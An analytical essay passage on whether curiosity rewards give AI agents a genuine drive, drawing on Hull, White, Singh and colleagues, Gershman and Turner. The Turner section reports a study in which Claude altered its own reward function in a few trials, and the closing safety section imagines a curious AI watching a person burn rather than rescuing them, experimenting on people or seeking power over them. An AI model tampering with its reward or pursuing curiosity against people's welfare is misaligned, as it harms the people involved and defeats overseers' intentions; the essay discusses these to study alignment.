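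### Three accounts of a drive

In Clark Hull's 1943 theory, drives come from four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An animal that lacks food becomes aroused, and it learns to repeat whatever reduces the arousal. A sound that regularly comes before food can become rewarding too, but the effect wears off unless food still follows the sound occasionally. Engineers can give a robot something like a drive in Hull's sense by rewarding it whenever its battery returns to a safe level. Rewarding a robot for novelty does not give it such a drive, because novelty meets no physical need.

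Experiments on rats had already challenged this kind of theory. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment from 1930 in which rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. In another, from 1955, rats with no unmet needs preferred exploring a maze to returning to their nest. Some of Hull's followers suggested that novelty makes animals anxious and that exploring relieves the anxiety, but frightened animals generally explored less. Others suggested that animals explore because exploring has led to food in the past, but animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such a link.

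A third group added drives to the list, such as one for exploring and one for handling objects. White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, objected that this would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. As Barto summarises it, exploring meets no bodily need, and it fades gradually instead of ending in a clear climax. An exploring animal also seeks novelty, although in Hull's theory it should try to get rid of whatever arouses it. White proposed a single motive, to deal effectively with the world, which operates when no bodily need is urgent. Among the machine rewards, empowerment is closest to this motive because it measures how much influence an agent can have.

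Hull's theory could perhaps survive if uncertainty counted as a need. Kaplan and Oudeyer mention a 1972 proposal that people are mainly motivated to reduce uncertainty. Critics replied that people often try to increase it. A learner driven only to keep uncertainty low could stay in a dark, silent room, whereas one driven to gain information would have to leave.

A broader account defines a drive as a lasting internal disposition to seek a kind of thing for its own sake. White's motive and hunger both count, and a machine's curiosity could too, since the definition doesn't require a body. Woodworth similarly thought that a reward or punishment may start an activity, but that the activity runs freely "only when it is running on its own drive".

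The reward determines what a curious machine would be seeking. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology sorts intrinsic rewards by what they measure. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the agent knows or can predict its surroundings. Competence-based rewards depend on how well it achieves goals it sets itself, which is closer to White's idea. Morphological rewards depend only on patterns in the sensory signals, such as how closely sight and sound vary together. A disposition to seek such patterns might be a drive, but few people would call it curiosity.

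### Five tests and five systems

The broader account suggests five tests for a drive to seek information:

1. The system acts to get information, instead of only learning from what arrives.
2. It does so in many kinds of situation, so a single fixed habit can't explain it.
3. It sometimes gives up another reward for information, as the monkeys gave up water.
4. It seeks information that it has no further use for.
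5. It continues after the reward for seeking information has stopped.

The table applies them to five systems.

| System | Acts to get information | In many situations | At a cost | With no further use | After the reward stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering network | No | No | No | No | No |
| Query-selection rule | Yes | Only within its labelling task | No | No | Has no such reward |
| Agent in training on a curiosity reward | Yes | Often | Yes, if the bonus is large enough | Yes, if it has no task | Depends on how the reward stops |
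| The same agent, frozen | Clearly only if it has a memory | Often | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Language model told that it is curious | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Has no known reward of this kind |

A clustering network such as DeepCluster fails from the start, because it groups the images it receives and fetches nothing.

Uncertainty sampling requests information, and every request takes up a person's time. But the program has no other reward to give up, and it asks for labels only to improve a classifier. Barto cites a further condition from McFarland and Bösser, who argue that it makes sense to speak of motives only if an agent decides by weighing alternatives, which clockwork doesn't do. A program that scores 10,000 photographs and picks one arguably meets this condition, but it scores them all by the same measure and has no other goal to weigh against getting the next label.

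An agent being trained on a curiosity reward is a much better candidate for having a drive of its own. Burda and colleagues' agents explored dozens of games without earning any points for it. If the curiosity bonus is large enough, an agent will also pass up a coin to visit an unfamiliar room. One could object that the agent gives up nothing, because the training program adds both rewards into one total. But a person who spends a free afternoon in a museum instead of earning overtime pay also makes a single choice between two attractions, and that choice still shows that information can outweigh another attraction.

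Freezing the agent removes only part of what motivation does. Baldassarre lists three functions: selecting a behaviour, setting how much energy goes into it, and producing the signals that drive learning. A frozen policy no longer learns from rewards, but it still selects behaviour.

Another sign of a drive may be that behaviour changes as soon as the learner's internal state does. In an experiment that Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When tested later on a full stomach, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to find out that food was now less rewarding. For curiosity, the relevant state is what the learner already knows.

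A frozen policy without a memory can't respond to that state. Suppose left-hand doors usually led to new rooms during training. A policy that receives only the current view will keep taking the left-hand door, even in a house where it has already done so 50 times. A policy with a memory can try the other door once the left-hand room is familiar. Elmoznino and colleagues' frozen policies did something similar when they chose measurements based on earlier results.

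The language model is the hardest to judge. On the island, agents explored about as widely without the description of a curious character, so that description can't be the whole explanation. But a model that has learned from a vast amount of writing by curious people may be able to act like them without a preference for information strong enough to win out over a competing goal. To test this, researchers could give the model a rewarded task and place something interesting but useless nearby. They would also have to vary the instructions, since a model may explore only because it interprets them as a request to explore.

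### The case for a drive

The argument that a curiosity-trained agent has a drive needs three premises:

1. A lasting internal disposition to seek information for its own sake is a drive.
2. Training on a curiosity reward can give a policy a lasting disposition to seek information.
3. The policy seeks the information for its own sake and not as a means to something else.

The first premise is a choice of definition. Hull would have rejected it, and so would anyone who thinks a drive has to be felt. Someone who accepts it can still doubt the other two premises.

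There is fair evidence for the second. In *Doom*, the habits that Pathak and colleagues' agent learned from curiosity carried over to a new map, and Elmoznino and colleagues' policies worked on new problems of the same kind. The word "seek" also implies that the policy is an agent in more than name. In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learners can satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a world model to look ahead can act for reasons in some sense. If Butlin is right, "seek" is more than a figure of speech, especially for agents that plan. But a program can plan, as chess programs do, without being curious about anything.

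The third premise is the weakest because the same behaviour can come from a wish to know, a habit, or a plan to earn points later.

### Who chose the reward

A common objection is that engineers wrote the curiosity reward, so any resulting drive belongs to them, not the machine. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, reply that animals didn't choose their rewards either. Evolution probably made exploring and playing rewarding because they helped animals reproduce.

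Singh and colleagues built a simulation to show how this could happen. An agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes in the corners. A closed box could hold food, which escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening it. Only eating increased the agent's evolutionary fitness. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and no food appeared during the first 10,000, so nothing it did in that time could directly improve its fitness.

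The best of 54,000 reward formulas gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes relatively rewarding even without food. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

Another simulation produced a reward that looks more like one of Hull's drives. Only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward formulas tested, every one that beat the best reward based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because agents rewarded too strongly for not being thirsty drank so often that they ate too little.

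The simulations show that a process selecting only for fitness can produce a reward for exploring. They don't show that the simulated agents had drives, but they do weaken the objection, because human curiosity also has an outside origin. Engineers, unlike evolution, have a purpose. But parents may also have their own purpose in sending a child to piano lessons, and the child may still come to love the piano.

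Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a machine that chooses its own goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent a goal and an estimate of how much reward it can expect. Gershman adds a higher level that picks goals according to how much better than expected the agent is likely to do:

attraction of a goal = value the agent can achieve − value it currently expects

In a simple case, value could be the chance of success, reduced for delay:

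| Goal | Achievable value | Expected value | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box with a familiar latch | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Open a box with a new latch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Open a box that somebody has welded shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should choose the new latch until its estimate catches up. This formula also makes cheating harder. An agent that could set its own rewards might make everything rewarding, but its expectations would rise too, and the attraction would fall to zero.

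Gershman connects the idea with children's play. In one experiment, children aged four and five could take a pencil within reach on a wall or jump for a higher one. Most of those told to fetch a pencil took the easy one, while those invited to play tended to jump. The children who jumped seem to have chosen a harder goal and then pursued it sensibly.

The proposal isn't yet a practical algorithm, and it wouldn't satisfy a determined critic, because Gershman still wrote the rule for choosing goals. But people didn't choose what makes a goal attractive to them either, so if a drive had to be entirely self-chosen to count as one's own, people wouldn't have drives of their own.

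### When the reward stops

Mohammad Yasir Shah, an AI researcher, gives a popular version of another objection in *The Kashmir Monitor*: "Strip away that reward function and the exploring stops." Whether the exploring stops depends on what happens to the policy after the reward function is removed.

A self-directed learner keeps exploring after engineers freeze its policy, because the weights that produce the exploration remain. Kutscher and colleagues' virtual flies, for example, kept moving in their characteristic ways with frozen policies. But this persistence is weak evidence of a drive, because every frozen policy keeps producing the behavior it learned, useful or not.

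If engineers remove the reward but continue training, the result depends on the algorithm and on what other rewards remain. In the simplest method, the size of each weight change is proportional to the reward, so the policy stops changing if no reward remains. Other methods compare each reward with an expected amount. After the removal, rewards are lower than expected, so training makes the agent's recent actions less likely until the expected amount adjusts.

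A competing reward has a larger effect. Suppose the agent now earns a point for every step it spends beside a door. Exploring uses steps that could have earned points, so training will reduce it, except where it helps the agent find a door. Shah's claim is largely right here, though the exploring fades instead of stopping at once.

An agent that stops exploring when it is retrained without a reward for exploring may still have had a drive to explore before. A rat might well lose interest too if its brain were changed so that exploring no longer produced any reward signal, and it then went on learning. This is a closer comparison than taking away the rat's food, which is a different reward. A disposition can be real and lasting under normal conditions even if retraining can remove it.

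### Reward and goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that training with a reward doesn't make reward the policy's goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to the action, and those concern rubbish and bins. The robot may never have computed anything about the button, so it need not have any tendency to press it, even if it later learns what the button does. The fact that training selects for high reward doesn't show that reward is the policy's goal, since evolution selected for offspring and people still want many other things.

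Turner defends this view in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. The essay cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude in stages meant to lead it towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now thinks that a model could come to seek reward more easily than he thought in 2022, because language models learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Critics add that a policy which aims directly at reward would score higher whenever doing the task as intended does not earn the most reward, so training might favour it.

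Turner's argument implies that an agent rewarded for novelty doesn't necessarily seek novelty. It may instead have learned to seek corridors, doors or whatever else accompanied novelty during training. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a choice between a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar open field.

The argument doesn't rule out a drive, though. A person who likes pizza wants pizza, not a signal in the brain. Similarly, an agent with a drive for information would want the information, not the points it earns for curiosity. If it could have either a new room or points, but not both, it would choose the room. An agent that chose the points would be seeking reward and using information only as a way to get it.

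A disposition to seek novelty can also arise without any reward, as it did in Twomey and Westermann's network and in the model of infant looking in *Autonomous visual exploration creates developmental change in familiarity and novelty seeking behaviors*. Perone and Spencer, who built that model, say that in one sense nothing motivated its shift towards new objects, but that in another sense the motive lies in the connections that distinguish known objects from unknown ones and direct the model's gaze. The second sense fits the broader definition of a drive, so looking for a reward formula can miss one.

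### Exploring as a means

An agent might seek information only because it helps with something else. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, sums up this objection. A comment on the post argues from an engineering perspective that agents learn to explore if exploring increases their reward, but not if they can solve the environment without exploring.

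A small game shows how task reward alone can train an agent to explore. The game has three buttons. A safe button always gives 0.6 points. One of the other two gives 1 point per press and the other gives nothing, and the program assigns these rewards at random before each game. An agent with a memory can try one of the unknown buttons and then stay with it or switch to the other.

| Presses in the game | Average points from the safe button | Average points from trying an unknown button first |
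|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 9.5 |

In a game of ten presses, the best policy tries an unknown button first, although that press earns 0.1 points less on average than the safe one. The agent accepts this lower expected reward to gain information, and it continues to do so in new games after its weights have been frozen, without ever having received a curiosity reward. The agent that viewed a photograph through a movable window also had to look for information before it could earn its point.

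In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks with memory on small gambling problems, with the winnings as the only reward. With their weights frozen, the networks still tried the options in a new problem before settling on one, and they did about as well as algorithms designed for such problems.

Such agents act to get information, give up points for it and keep seeking it without further reward. A drive would also lead them to seek information they have no further use for. In a game with only one press, an agent that values only points should choose the safe button. An agent that also values information for its own sake might press an unknown one if the information is worth more to it than the 0.1 points.

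An agent trained only on ten-press games may try an unknown button in a one-press game out of habit, which complicates even this test. If the habit were narrow, it would be a mistake and not a drive. But an agent that kept seeking useless information in many settings would meet the broader definition, even if its exploring began as a means to reward. Woodworth allowed for this when he said that an activity started by a reward can later run on its own drive.

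Exploring can be useful to somebody else without being a means to an end for the agent that explores. Engineers add curiosity rewards in the hope of building better agents, and exploring evolved to be rewarding because it helped animals survive. But an agent that has no task and makes no plans for what it finds isn't using the information as a means.

On the broader definition, an agent being trained only on a curiosity reward has the best claim to a drive among the five systems. Once frozen, it keeps much of that claim if it has a memory and still chooses unfamiliar things that it can't use. Most experiments on curiosity rewards measure scores or map coverage, which can't distinguish such a drive from habit.

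### Acting curious and feeling curious

None of these tests can show whether a machine feels curious. Shah distinguishes a system that behaves as though it is curious from one that experiences curiosity, and says that nobody has a reliable test for the experience. Kaplan and Oudeyer describe their robots as bored with familiar situations when the robots' program measures little learning progress in them.

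Some theories of motivation include feelings. Barto describes hedonic theories, which explain behaviour by pleasant and unpleasant mental states, and Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation by the satisfaction an activity brings. A machine that passed every behavioural test might still lack intrinsic motivation under such a definition, although it could have a drive under the broader definition without feeling anything.

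### Curiosity and safety

A drive for information matters for safety even if the system feels nothing, because the drive could influence what a capable system does when people want something else. In part 3 of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says an innate drive for curiosity may be essential for general intelligence, but he doesn't put an innate drive to be kind to one's friends in that category. Engineers could therefore have a practical reason to build in curiosity but not kindness.

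Byrnes argues that the curiosity could then compete with the goals people intended. He imagines an AI that cares about a person in a burning house but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. Suppose rescuing the person earns 10 points and watching earns 12 points for new information, multiplied by β, the weight of the curiosity reward. Watching scores higher when β is 1. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the score for watching to 6, so rescue scores higher, but a more unusual event could reverse the result again.

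That calculation assumes the AI acts on the reward formula, which Turner's argument gives reason to doubt. Part 10 of the series distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. The reward may not match what people want, or the values the system learns may not match the reward. So even a carefully weighted curiosity reward could produce a system far more curious than its designers intended, or hardly curious at all.

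One possible remedy is to reduce the curiosity reward to zero during training. Byrnes thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could do without this reward, because it would look for information whenever that served its other goals. He compares this to chess, where a program needs no separate reward for protecting its queen because it can learn that losing the queen usually loses the game. But setting the reward to zero doesn't erase what the policy has already learned. Further training on the intended task would have to gradually weaken the old disposition, and developers would have to test whether it was gone.

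In 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, Elon Musk argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. The argument is a partial response to the fear of an AI that cares only about a trivial goal. An AI that valued information would have a reason not to destroy the only known civilisation, because a great deal of information would be lost with it.

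A curious AI wouldn't necessarily treat people well just because it found them interesting. Biologists find fruit flies interesting, and fix their heads in place to study them. The AI might learn more from experimenting on people than from leaving them alone, or it might keep a small number of people and use everyone else's resources to build a larger telescope.

Musk's argument also depends on which kind of curiosity the AI has. An agent that seeks surprise could prefer watching a screen of static to watching people. One that seeks learning progress would lose interest in people once it could predict them, or if it could not get better at predicting them. One that seeks empowerment would try to gain influence over what happens, and people who make their own decisions could limit that influence. The argument holds only if the AI stays interested in people, prefers observing them to interfering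 with them, and doesn't find something more interesting to do with the same matter and energy. None of the curiosity rewards that researchers have tested includes a term for people's welfare, so engineers would have to add one separately.
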